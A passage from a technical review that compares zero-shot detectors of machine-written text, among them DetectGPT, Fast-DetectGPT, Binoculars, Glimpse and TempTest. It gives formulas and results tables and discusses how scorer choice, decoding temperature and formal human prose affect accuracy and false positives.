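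Miao and colleagues found the same weakness in LLaMA2, but not in Vicuna, a chatbot built by further training of a LLaMA model. Each model scored its own text, with 200 queries per text. DetectGPT's AUROC was:

| Dataset | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.707 | 0.580 | 0.952 | 0.935 |
| Wikipedia | 0.528 | 0.455 | 0.884 | 0.757 |
| Stories | 0.462 | 0.427 | 0.938 | 0.967 |

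The rewrites came from T5-large, which probably lowered all of these numbers. The difference between the LLaMA2 and Vicuna columns more likely comes from chat training, which tends to make a model's output more predictable to itself. T5 can't explain that difference, because both models' texts went through it. All four models write one token at a time, and the detector scored each text with the model that wrote it, but those two conditions evidently don't guarantee detection.

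LLaMA2's text contains a signal that DetectGPT missed. Miao and colleagues replaced most of the model queries with estimates from a Gaussian process, which predicts a rewrite's log-probability from its similarity to rewrites already scored. At each step, their program sends LLaMA2 the rewrite whose log-probability it can predict least well. With four queries per text, the AUROC for the two LLaMA2 models was between 0.76 and 0.90. Miao and colleagues suggest that random rewrites are too similar to each other to be informative. This similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because DetectGPT's AUROC stayed near 0.5 on LLaMA2's stories even with 200 queries. They also found that their program tends to select rewrites with much lower log-probabilities than random ones, which suggests that it measures something slightly different from DetectGPT's average.

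Measuring the probabilities a model assigns to a text is also different from prompting the model to classify the text. When Baidya and colleagues used Mistral-7B as a detector in the second way, it could not reliably identify its own outputs.

### Chat models, hidden prompts and successors

The main DetectGPT and DetectLLM experiments tested base models that continued the opening of a real document. They did not test the usual classroom case, in which a chatbot answers an instruction that the detector never sees. Vicuna's results show that a chat model can score its own text well, but Vicuna was also given the first 30 tokens of a document to continue.

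ChatGPT's text was harder still to detect, because its probabilities were not available, so the detector had to use another model's. In tests by Miao and colleagues with 15 queries per text, DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.40 to 0.64 with LLaMA2-13B as the scorer and 0.60 to 0.73 with Vicuna-13B. *AGENT-X* (2025) used GPT-Neo to score news, stories and medical texts by newer chat models. DetectGPT averaged 0.82 on ChatGPT, 0.62 on GPT-4 and about 0.80 on two Claude 3 models. Plain log-probability from the same scorer did better, with 0.94 on ChatGPT and 0.82 on GPT-4.

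In those tests, the step that made DetectGPT better than plain log-probability on open models made it worse, probably because a text can be predictable to many models without lying near a local peak in each model's log-probability. *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (2024) also found no advantage for DetectGPT across 12 generators, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 Turbo. DetectGPT and plain log-probability both averaged 0.71, while LRR averaged 0.80.

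Fast-DetectGPT, which replaces the T5 rewrites with alternatives drawn from a model's next-token distributions, averaged 0.86 in the same comparison. In the *AGENT-X* tests it reached 0.96 on ChatGPT and 0.91 on GPT-4. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models, have largely replaced DetectGPT.

Researchers now use DetectGPT mainly as a baseline. In *DetectAnyLLM* (2025), its AUROC was 0.67 in one group of tests and close to 0.5 in two others. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) adds a calibration step meant to improve the scores of older detectors, including DetectGPT. The original method also does poorly on computer code.

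## Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars: scoring with a different model

DetectGPT lost its advantage when it had to score ChatGPT's text with another model. Two later detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, do much better under the same restriction. Both compare the text's log-perplexity with the value expected from a language model's own predictions at the same positions, without rewriting the text.

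### Fast-DetectGPT's score

DetectGPT's rewrites change the context of every later token, so the scorer has to process each rewrite from the beginning. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the text fixed and considers alternatives to one token at a time. An alternative at position $j$ follows the original tokens before it and doesn't affect any other position. One run of the scorer over the text gives the next-token distribution at every position, which includes the probability of every alternative.

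Suppose someone drew a new token at each position from the scorer's distribution $p$, with the context always taken from the original text. The log-probability of these draws would have the mean

$$\mu = \sum_j \mu_j, \qquad \mu_j = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<j}) \log p(w \mid x_{<j})$$

and the variance

$$\sigma^2 = \sum_j \Big( \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<j}) \log^2 p(w \mid x_{<j}) - \mu_j^2 \Big)$$

The variances simply add up because the draws are independent. The score is the text's actual log-probability minus this mean, divided by the standard deviation:

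$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Bao and colleagues call it the conditional probability curvature, but it is easier to understand through the equipartition theorem. Each $\mu_j$ is the entropy $H_j$ with the sign reversed, so $\mu = -nh$, while $\log p(x) = -nl$ and $\sigma = n\lambda$. Therefore

$$d(x) = \frac{h - l}{\lambda}$$

The score is the number of $\lambda$ by which the log-perplexity falls below the average entropy.

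For example, suppose the scorer gives four tokens the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 at each of 100 positions. The entropy is 1.21 nats per token, so the expected total surprise is 121.4, with a standard deviation of 5.3. A writer who uses the four tokens 44, 33, 15 and 8 times scores 0. A writer who uses them 60, 30, 8 and 2 times has a total surprise of 102.7 and scores 3.5.

The first writer behaves exactly like the scorer, so the theorem predicts a score of 0 for text that a model samples from its own unmodified distributions. Bao and colleagues report scores of about 3 for machine-written news and about 0 for human news. The detector therefore flags text that is more predictable than the scorer's distributions imply. A test for $l$ close to $h$ would have flagged the human articles instead. Some decoding settings make text more predictable, and chat training probably does too.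 With stand-in models as scorers, Fast-DetectGPT reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on ChatGPT but only 0.87 on GPT-3, an OpenAI model without chat training. Bao and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning and human feedback push a model towards high-probability tokens.

By default, Fast-DetectGPT draws 10,000 alternatives per position to estimate what the sums above calculate exactly. Using the sums is about 10% faster, and detection accuracy is almost identical. On news texts generated by five models, DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT took about four minutes.

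### Results with and without the generator

The five open models were the same as in the DetectGPT experiments, and the texts were again news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories. When each model scored its own text, the average AUROC was 0.989, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT and 0.868 for plain log-probability. Nearly all the gain comes from subtracting the expected value. On ChatGPT's news texts, this step reduced the standard deviation of the token scores from 2.19 to 1.63 by removing much of the variation between easy and difficult positions. Dividing by $\sigma$ added only 0.002 to the AUROC.

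The subtraction also helps when a model's log-probabilities do not reliably distinguish its own text from human text. On Wikipedia continuations by LLaMA-13B, plain log-probability had an AUROC of 0.51 and DetectGPT 0.52, but Fast-DetectGPT reached 0.87 with the same model as scorer.

For unknown generators, Bao and colleagues use two fixed models. GPT-J supplies the alternatives and GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, scores them. If $q$ is GPT-J's distribution and $p$ is GPT-Neo's, the expected value becomes

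$$\mu = \sum_j \sum_w q(w \mid x_{<j}) \log p(w \mid x_{<j})$$

This requires one run of each model. The pair's average AUROC on text from the five open models was 0.968, higher than DetectGPT's when it scored with the generators themselves. The pair detected 87% of ChatGPT's stories at a false positive rate of 1%, but detecting 89% of GPT-4's stories required a false positive rate of almost 10%.

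### Binoculars and the capybara problem

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, combine the same two quantities in a ratio. Their detector uses two closely related models, the base model Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, Falcon-7B-Instruct. Let $b$ be the base model's distribution and $c$ the instruction-tuned model's. The Binoculars score is

$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log c(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_w b(w \mid x_{<i}) \log c(w \mid x_{<i})}$$

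The numerator of the Binoculars score is the text's log-perplexity under the tuned model. The denominator is the cross-perplexity, which is how surprising tokens drawn from the base model's predictions would be to the tuned model, on average. Both models must split text into the same tokens. A low score means that the actual tokens were less surprising than tokens drawn from the base model would have been, and Binoculars labels a text as machine-written if its score is below 0.901. If the same model filled both roles, the denominator would be the entropy of its predictions. Hans and colleagues tried this with Falcon-7B and found it competitive but slightly worse than using two models.

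Binoculars uses a ratio to handle text whose prompt the detector never sees. The paper's example is a request to GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The response describes "Dr. Capy Cosmos", who studies black holes and peers through telescopes with large, round eyes. Without the prompt, this text is unexpected. Falcon gave it a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a plain perplexity detector would attribute it to a person. DetectGPT also classified it as human.

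The Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies a cross-perplexity of about 3.0. This expected surprise was high because a subject this odd allows many continuations, so the models' predictions were spread widely. GPT-4's actual words were much less surprising than expected. At the same cross-perplexity, the text would have needed a log-perplexity above 2.7 to be classified as human.

The ratio corrects for the prompt only indirectly. When the word "capybara" first appears, it adds its full surprise to the numerator, but the denominator rises only if the models were already uncertain at that point. Such words have less effect on the score of a long answer, but a short answer full of unusual names might still look human-written.

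### Detection rates and false alarms

Hans and colleagues tested Binoculars on ChatGPT's news articles, creative writing and student essays from an earlier detection study, and on texts by LLaMA-2 and Falcon that continued human news and medical writing. They report detection at a false positive rate of 0.01%. On the ChatGPT texts, Binoculars and plain perplexity from the same Falcon models compare as follows:

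| Texts | AUROC, perplexity | Detected, perplexity | Detected, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.00 | 86% | 93% |
| News | 0.99 | 65% | 95% |
| Student essays | 1.00 | 78% | 98% |

Plain perplexity has an almost perfect AUROC here, and the ratio does better only when false positives have to be very rare. But a false positive rate of 0.01% is one text in 10,000, and the news collection had only 2,500 human texts. Meeting that limit there means flagging no human text at all, which could happen even if the true rate were 0.1%. The threshold for each false positive rate also came from the same texts used to measure detection, which makes the figures optimistic.

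Changing the writing style had little effect. When Hans and colleagues told LLaMA-2-13B-chat to write like a pirate, the share of texts Binoculars missed rose by only one percentage point. A change of model version may matter more. Binoculars missed 10% of the GPT-4 answers in Open Orca, a public collection of prompts and model answers. When Hans and colleagues sent 129 of those prompts to GPT-4 in March 2024, Binoculars missed 58% of the new answers. It missed only 3% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers.

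Hans and colleagues also tried 11 famous human texts that a model might have memorised, and Binoculars flagged three of them. The table shows those three and two others next to the capybara text:

| Text | Log-perplexity | Cross-perplexity | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on the capybara | 2.20 | 3.0 | 0.73 | machine |
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | machine |
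| Excerpt from *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, chapter 1 | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | human |

The ratio correctly classifies Bob Dylan's song as human-written, even though the song's log-perplexity is about half that of GPT-4's text, but it still misclassifies the Constitution as machine-generated. The *Cosmos* excerpt is also flagged, but its log-perplexity of 2.39 is far too high for a passage Falcon has memorised, so memorisation can't be the reason. Hans and colleagues consider the labels consistent with what Binoculars measures, which is how likely a language model would be to produce the text. Those labels make sense for plagiarism checks, but not for deciding whether a person wrote something.

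Non-native writers are another concern, since their vocabulary may be more limited and their sentences more predictable. Hans and colleagues cite a study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of essays by non-native speakers of English. On a different collection, from a website where learners post essays for correction, Binoculars labelled 99.67% as human, both before and after grammar correction. This is a good result, but it still means that about one essay in 300 is wrongly flagged, more than 30 times the 0.01% rate in the headline results. The comparison tests only the effect of correcting grammar, so it doesn't show how Binoculars treats native speakers writing on the same subjects.

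### Glimpse: filling in the hidden probabilities

A stand-in model can be large and closed. Some companies let customers submit a text and get back the probability of each token and of the few most probable alternatives at each position. These probabilities are enough to compute log-perplexity, but the expected value in Fast-DetectGPT's score depends on the whole distribution. *Glimpse*, by some of the Fast-DetectGPT researchers, estimates the rest of the distribution.

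The estimate is possible because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on which tokens they belong to. In the simplest version, each hidden probability is a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the one before it (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one above). If the interface reveals the top $K$ probabilities, the last of which is $p_K$, and the remaining tokens share the probability $p_{\text{rest}}$, then

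$$\lambda \approx \frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{p_K + p_{\text{rest}}}$$

After the word "President", for instance, a model might give "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. The other tokens have a total probability of 0.28, so $\lambda = 0.28/0.39 = 0.72$. The estimated probability is then 0.079 for the fourth token, 0.057 for the fifth, and so on. The entropy is 1.90 nats, but only 0.95 if the calculation ignores everything after the third token.

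Another version uses a Zipf curve, which describes how word frequencies fall with rank, and a third uses a small neural network trained on GPT-Neo's distributions. The geometric version matches real distributions least closely but detects machine text about as well as the others. In one comparison with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, leaving out the hidden tokens reduced the average AUROC from 0.963 to 0.931.

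The main test used news, stories and medical answers from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fast-DetectGPT had an average AUROC of 0.906 with GPT-J and GPT-Neo, and 0.954 with GPT-3.5 as the only scorer. The gain was largest for Gemini's text, from 0.807 to 0.924. For GPT-4's text, the AUROC was 0.965 when GPT-4 was the scorer, compared with 0.900 for GPT-J and GPT-Neo.

The scorer did not always need to match the generator. GPT-3.5, essentially the model behind this version of ChatGPT, detected ChatGPT's text with an AUROC of 0.977 when used as the scorer. Babbage, an OpenAI model with only 1.3 billion parameters, reached 0.976. The method also requires the provider to return probabilities for text the customer supplies, and many companies offer no interface that does this.

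### Does shared training data explain the transfer?

A stand-in is usually said to work because auto-regressive models resemble one another. Hans and colleagues speculate that Binoculars transfers between models because nearly all use the same kind of neural network and learn from similar web pages, collected at around the same time. Similar training would give them similar next-token distributions, so the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ between generator and scorer would be small.

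Bao and colleagues had offered a related explanation for a failure. GPT-J and GPT-Neo learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and as a pair they did worse on the LLaMA models. Bao and colleagues suspected that LLaMA's training data overlapped less with the Pile. Their results for individual generators allow a rough check. The AUROCs here are averages over news, Wikipedia and stories:

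| Generator | Training data | Scored by itself | Scored by GPT-J and GPT-Neo | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | the Pile | 0.975 | 0.940 | 0.035 |
| OPT-13B | larger set that draws on the Pile | 0.986 | 0.939 | 0.047 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | ROOTS, a different collection | 0.994 | 0.942 | 0.052 |
| LLaMA-13B | web pages, code, Wikipedia, books | 0.936 | 0.809 | 0.127 |
| LLaMA2-13B | new mix of public data | 0.935 | 0.789 | 0.146 |

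The LLaMA models fit the explanation, but BLOOM doesn't: it was trained on a different collection, yet lost hardly more than OPT, whose training data drew on the Pile. Different collections can still contain many of the same pages, and nobody measured the overlap, so the table isn't conclusive. But it suggests that something else made LLaMA difficult to detect, especially since the LLaMA models were also the hardest to detect when they scored their own text.

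*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023) tests this more directly, using 23 models to score text from 15 generators with a DetectGPT-style score. For text by OPT-6.7B, the AUROC was 0.91 when the model scored its own text and between 0.87 and 0.89 when smaller OPT models scored it. The smallest GPT-Neo, which was also trained on the Pile, reached 0.86. A GPT-2 model of about the same size, trained on a different set of web pages, reached 0.84. Shared training data seems to help, but only by about 0.02 in this comparison.

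Differences between models with the same training data were much larger. OPT-125M and OPT-6.7B were trained on the same text and have the same design, but OPT-125M had an AUROC of 0.81 on ChatGPT's output, while OPT-6.7B had only 0.58. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested versions of the Pythia models saved at several points during training. The finished version was consistently the worst detector, and an intermediate version was the best. This suggests that resemblance between well-trained models isn't the whole explanation, because more training should then have improved detection.

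This is probably because larger and more fully trained models predict human writing better, which leaves a smaller gap between human and machine text for a detector to use. In the experiments, OPT-6.7B assigned the human texts a higher probability than OPT-125M did, and often at least as high a probability as it assigned the machine texts. OPT-125M assigned the machine texts a clearly higher probability than the human texts. A good stand-in has to predict machine text better than human text, and shared training data can make both more predictable.

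Larger scorers sometimes do better. In *Glimpse*, GPT-3.5 outperformed both Babbage and the open pair with Fast-DetectGPT's score. Plain log-probability also did better with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-Neo, with average AUROCs of 0.873 and 0.837. The best scorer size depends on the score and the models involved. All the generators and scorers in these comparisons produce text from left to right, so that property can't explain why some pairs transfer well and others barely work.

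### Changing the scorer

If the right scorer is hard to predict, a detector's published results may not hold with a different scorer. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that detectors of this kind are highly sensitive to the choice of stand-in model. Its experiments compare detectors rather than scorers, so they support this conclusion only indirectly, but they show how poorly a detector can transfer to other benchmarks. On RAID, a benchmark with 11 generators and eight kinds of text, Fast-DetectGPT caught 2% of the machine-generated texts and Binoculars caught 80%. On M4, which covers several languages, they caught 0% and 44%.

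Thresholds explain part of this. Fast-DetectGPT flagged at most 0.35% of the human texts in any of the three collections, so its threshold was far too strict for these texts. Binoculars' threshold was too loose on RAID, where it flagged 10.9% of the human texts.

Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026), in *SPADE*, provide the missing comparison of scorers. They ran both detectors with three pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and its chat version: Falcon-7B from 2023, LLaMA-3.1-8B from 2024 and Qwen3-8B from 2025. They used texts from RAID and from EvoBench, a benchmark with successive versions of several model families. Averaged over the two benchmarks, the AUROC and the share of machine texts detected at a false positive rate of 5% were:

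| Scorer | Plain log-probability | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.74 (18.5%) | 0.84 (44.7%) | 0.86 (59.9%) |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.75 (22.2%) | 0.87 (58.9%) | 0.88 (63.5%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.80 (28.7%) | 0.70 (27.5%) | 0.73 (35.3%) |

The newest pair, Qwen3, is by far the worst for both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. With it, both detectors have a lower AUROC than plain log-probability, which they were meant to improve on. The base version of Qwen3 separates human from machine text better than the other two base models, so the problem seems to come from the expected value that both detectors use as a correction.

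Jiang and colleagues suggest that training Qwen3 for both step-by-step reasoning and ordinary chat changed the probability patterns the detectors rely on. This may be part of the reason, since both detectors use the chat version of each pair. But a third method in their comparison, which measures how much a text's score changes with the scorer's temperature, uses only the base model. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.80 with Falcon to 0.68 with LLaMA-3.1 and 0.63 with Qwen3.

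Newer scorers are not reliably better either. Replacing Falcon with LLaMA-3.1 improved both detectors, but replacing LLaMA-3.1 with Qwen3 made them much worse. *Glimpse* had reported a similar pattern when using single models as scorers for Fast-DetectGPT. Llama3-8B averaged 0.787, Qwen2.5-7B 0.746 and Phi-2 0.679, all well below the 0.906 of the much older GPT-J and GPT-Neo. The older models had the advantage of being used as a pair, but GPT-3.5 and Babbage each did better than that pair when used alone.

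A new scorer also needs a new threshold. Hans and colleagues chose the 0.901 cut-off for Binoculars for the two Falcon models, using labelled human and machine texts. Even a scorer with an excellent AUROC can miss most machine texts when the false positive rate must be very low. In one of their tests, a pair of LLaMA models had an AUROC of 0.997 but detected only 0.3% of the machine texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

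## One model under 37 decoding settings

A detector can fail because its scorer is a poor match for the generator, but it can also fail when the two are the same model, if the decoding setting changes. To measure the effect of the decoding setting, Dubois and colleagues generated all their machine texts with one auto-regressive base model, Llama-3.2-3B, and varied only the rule that picks each token.

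They took 2,000 human texts from the RAID benchmark, along with their prompts, and ran each prompt under 37 settings. This produced 74,000 machine texts of up to 512 tokens. One setting was plain sampling, which draws from the model's unmodified probabilities. The other 36 were six values each of temperature, top-k, top-p and three less common rules:

- A repetition penalty makes every token that the text already contains less likely.
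- Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to the entropy at that position.
- Eta sampling drops tokens below a probability cut-off, which is lower where the entropy is high.

### Human text is in the middle

With Llama-3.2-3B as the scorer, the human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3. The model's own texts, all generated one token at a time, averaged 2.6 at temperature 0.5 and 38.1 under plain sampling. A mild repetition penalty of 1.05 raised the average to 107.6, and a temperature of 1.3 raised it to 14,476.

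An older experiment found the same order. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web pages and scored the results with the same model. The perplexities for the settings that both experiments used are:

| Text | GPT-2 Large | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 38.1 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 13.1 | 19.1 |
| Human | 12.4 | 14.3 |
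| Temperature 0.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 |

For both models, the machine text goes from more predictable than human text to less predictable somewhere between temperature 0.9 and 1.

The Llama averages are rough, because a few extreme texts can dominate them. Locally typical sampling gave averages of 6.5, 306.8 and 19.7 at three consecutive values of its parameter, which is hard to explain without such outliers. But outliers are unlikely to explain the result for plain sampling. Cao and colleagues averaged logarithms, which are much less sensitive to extreme texts, and also found that base models' own text was less predictable than human text.

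At the other extreme, GPT-2's greedy text had a perplexity of only 1.5, and 74% of it ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.3% of the human text. Each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to its next repetition. Human text rarely follows the model's most probable words for long. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a basic property of language, since people avoid stating the obvious.

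### How temperature changes the score

The two-token model, with its probabilities of 0.9 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*, shows the mechanism. At temperature 0.5, the program squares both probabilities and rescales them, which gives $0.81/0.82 = 0.988$ and $0.01/0.82 = 0.012$. The detector still scores with 0.9 and 0.1. In bits per token, the expected log-perplexity is then:

| Temperature | Probability of *a* | Entropy | Divergence from scorer | Expected log-perplexity |
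|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.988 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.191 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.811 | 0.133 | 0.944 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.909 | 0.272 | 1.181 |

The two human writers in the earlier example scored 1.103 and 0.215. The machine text is more predictable than either writer's at temperature 0.5 and less predictable than either's at temperature 3.

Much smaller changes in temperature affect real models because they have so many unlikely tokens. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. Under plain sampling, the program picks one of the unlikely tokens 10% of the time. This rises to 24% at temperature 1.1 and 61% at temperature 1.3, and falls to about one in a million at temperature 0.5.

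Each unlikely token also makes the next prediction harder. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that entropy rises as GPT-2 and an older type of network generate more text. Cao and colleagues explain why more training data helps so little. In their simplified analysis, generation goes wrong when the language model draws a token that occurred only once in training. With $m$ training tokens, the probability of this is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $\alpha$ measures how steeply token frequencies fall with rank. For a collection of programs, $\alpha$ was 1.5, so a thousand times more data would cut this probability tenfold. For stories, $\alpha$ was 1.11, and the same increase would only halve it.

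### What happened to the detectors

Dubois and colleagues then ran Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. The two scorers were Llama-3.2-3B and its instruction-tuned version, which should be close to ideal for text by Llama-3.2-3B. Some of the results were:

| Setting | Perplexity | AUROC, Binoculars | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.993 | 0.947 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 | 0.873 |
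| Temperature 1.1 | 612.5 | 0.020 | 0.369 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.002 | 0.167 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 10.4 | 0.973 | 0.890 |
| Top-k 1,000 | 73.7 | 0.636 | 0.756 |
| Eta $10^{-4}$ | 17.4 | 0.767 | 0.780 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 107.6 | 0.071 | 0.444 |

Dubois and colleagues describe the fall from 0.99 to about 0.01 as a severe loss of accuracy, which is true for a detector with a fixed one-sided threshold. However, an AUROC of 0.002 means that the scores separate human and machine text almost perfectly, in the wrong direction. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold, for scores that are too high, would fix this, and the equipartition theorem also implies a two-sided test. Fast-DetectGPT's 0.444 under the repetition penalty is a worse failure, because the human and machine scores overlap almost completely and no threshold separates them.

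The most extreme results also come from poor text. At temperatures above 1, the output contains grammatical errors, switches between languages and often makes no sense. Eta sampling at $10^{-4}$ is a more realistic concern, because its texts came close to human ones on several measures of vocabulary and both detectors scored below 0.8 on them.

A classifier trained on a mixture of all the settings could still tell machine-generated text from human writing, with at least 95% accuracy on each setting. But its average accuracy fell to 72% when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human texts in the test with news articles from another source.

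### Entropy, disagreement and perplexity

To explain the failures, Dubois and colleagues correlated each detector's AUROC with properties of the text across 36 settings (all except plain sampling). AUROC fell as the scorer's average entropy rose (correlations of −0.91 for Binoculars and −0.94 for Fast-DetectGPT) and as the two scorers' predictions diverged (−0.85 and −0.90). In their account, odd text makes the predictions of the base and instruction-tuned models diverge, which both detectors treat as a sign of human writing.

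The paper concludes that perplexity is a weaker predictor, with correlations of only −0.46 and −0.61. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how well the points fit a straight line, and a few perplexities in the thousands distort them. The appendix also reports rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the settings. Perplexity's rank correlation is −0.94 for both detectors, nearly as strong as entropy's −0.98 and −0.97. Entropy, disagreement and perplexity all rise together in these texts, so the correlations can't show which of them causes the failures.

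AUROC barely correlated with how far a decoding setting moved the generator's distribution from the original (−0.06 for Binoculars and 0.05 for Fast-DetectGPT). Strong truncation changes the distribution a great deal and makes the text easy to detect.

Dubois and colleagues also tried a scorer that averages the distributions from all 37 settings. It raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.945 to 0.957 at temperature 0.9, but only from 0.020 to 0.034 at temperature 1.1. Averaging over many settings therefore doesn't fix a one-sided test.

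### Chat models leave less to change

These results come from a base model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 by their branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy. Chat training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

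Truncation has little to remove because so few plausible options are left. This helps explain why decoding settings affect chat models less, and why perplexity detectors often do well on chatbot text. The 37-setting results probably overstate how much an ordinary change in top-p or top-k would alter a chatbot's perplexity, and they don't show how a high temperature would affect it.

Yang and colleagues also found that the branching factor usually falls as a text gets longer, even for base models, whereas Cao and colleagues found rising entropy. The difference may come from decoding, because Yang and colleagues used top-p 0.9, which removes most of the unlikely tokens that can send a text off track. When they inserted unexpected context, the branching factor rose again.

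### Looking for the trace of temperature

If temperature changes a text's statistics, a detector can test for that change directly. Kempton, Burrell and Cheverall (2025), in *TempTest*, built one from the way temperature sampling rescales probabilities. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a text under plain sampling. At temperature $\tau$, the same model generates the text with probability

$$Q_\tau(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/\tau}}{\epsilon_\tau(x)}, \qquad \epsilon_\tau(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\sum_w p(w \mid x_{<i})^{1/\tau}$$

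The denominator is the product of all the rescaling factors along the text. The TempTest score is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{P(x)}{Q_\tau(x)} = \frac{1}{n}\log \epsilon_\tau(x) + \left(\frac{1}{\tau}-1\right) l$$

where $l$ is the log-perplexity. A positive score favours plain sampling and a negative one favours temperature sampling. In the two-token model with $\tau = 0.5$, the rescaling factor is always 0.82, whose base-2 logarithm is −0.286, so the score is $l - 0.286$. Plain samples average $+0.18$ and temperature-0.5 samples about $-0.10$.

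In this small model, the test is a perplexity threshold. In a real model, the rescaling factor is close to 1 where one token has most of the probability and much smaller where the probability is spread over many tokens, so the threshold depends on the text. As $\tau$ approaches 1, the score becomes proportional to log-perplexity minus entropy. Fast-DetectGPT uses this difference with the opposite sign. At $\tau = 1$, every text scores zero and the AUROC is 0.5.

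TempTest and Fast-DetectGPT accordingly gave similar results. Kempton and colleagues tested them on 50-token texts that five models had generated at temperature 0.8. When each model scored its own text, the average AUROC was 0.945 for TempTest, 0.936 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.813 for plain log-probability. When other models scored the text, TempTest averaged 0.815 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.809.

Kempton and colleagues expect the trace to survive as language models improve, because it comes from the decoding rule and not from errors in the model. But their proof covers only the choice between plain sampling and temperature sampling. They observed in experiments that human text looks more like plain sampling, but they have no theoretical explanation for this. For top-p sampling, the corresponding signal was too weak to produce useful results.

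Top-k sampling leaves a more obvious trace, since every token must be among the scorer's $k$ most likely tokens. But 61 of 500 human stories also contained a run of at least 30 tokens from the top 50. To tell such runs from machine text, Kempton and colleagues measured the total probability of the top 50 tokens. This measure had an AUROC of 0.695.

They also warn that a widely used software library applied top-k with $k = 50$ unless the user switched it off. At least three papers had reported top-50 results as plain sampling. This could explain some of the disagreement about whether a model's own text is more or less predictable than human text. Dubois and colleagues used the same library, but they had presumably switched the default off, because perplexities in the thousands would be very unlikely with only 50 candidates per position.

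### Formal prose and the missing half of the ratio

High temperatures also affect detectors that don't compute perplexity. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, took 100 machine texts that a trained classifier had identified and raised the generator's temperature. The classifier then labelled 86 as human. Its machine score tended to fall as a language model's log-perplexity for the text rose, with a correlation of −0.76.

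The same dependence on predictability harms people who write conventional, polished prose. The classifier gave the median formal essay by a native English speaker a 99.5% probability of being machine-written, compared with 10.5% for the median high-temperature machine text. Correcting the grammar of essays by non-native speakers raised their machine scores by 0.15 to 0.21. Hans and colleagues had found no such effect when they tested Binoculars.

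Smirnov then compared zero-shot scores on two groups of human texts, one formal and one informal. The AUROC here is the chance that a random formal text looks more machine-like than a random informal one, so a fair score would be near 0.5:

| Score | AUROC, formal against informal |
|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0.907 |
| Share of tokens that are the scorer's first choice | 0.870 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.675 |
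| Binoculars | 0.454 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.328 |

The first three scores treat formal prose as more machine-like. Binoculars is nearly neutral, and Fast-DetectGPT leans the other way, towards suspecting informal writers.

Smirnov explains the pattern through the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a text is for a machine and for a person:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{machine})}{p(x \mid \text{human})}$$

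*Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) notes that earlier work proved no detector can have a higher AUROC than one based on this ratio. Perplexity uses the text's probability under some language model in place of the numerator and leaves out the denominator.

Suppose a formal notice and a machine-written story each have 100 tokens, and someone knew both log-probabilities:

| | Formal notice by a person | Story by a machine |
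|---|---|---|
| Log-probability for a machine | −50 | −180 |
| Log-probability for a person | −45 | −200 |
| Log-perplexity under the machine model | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Log of the ratio | −5 | +20 |

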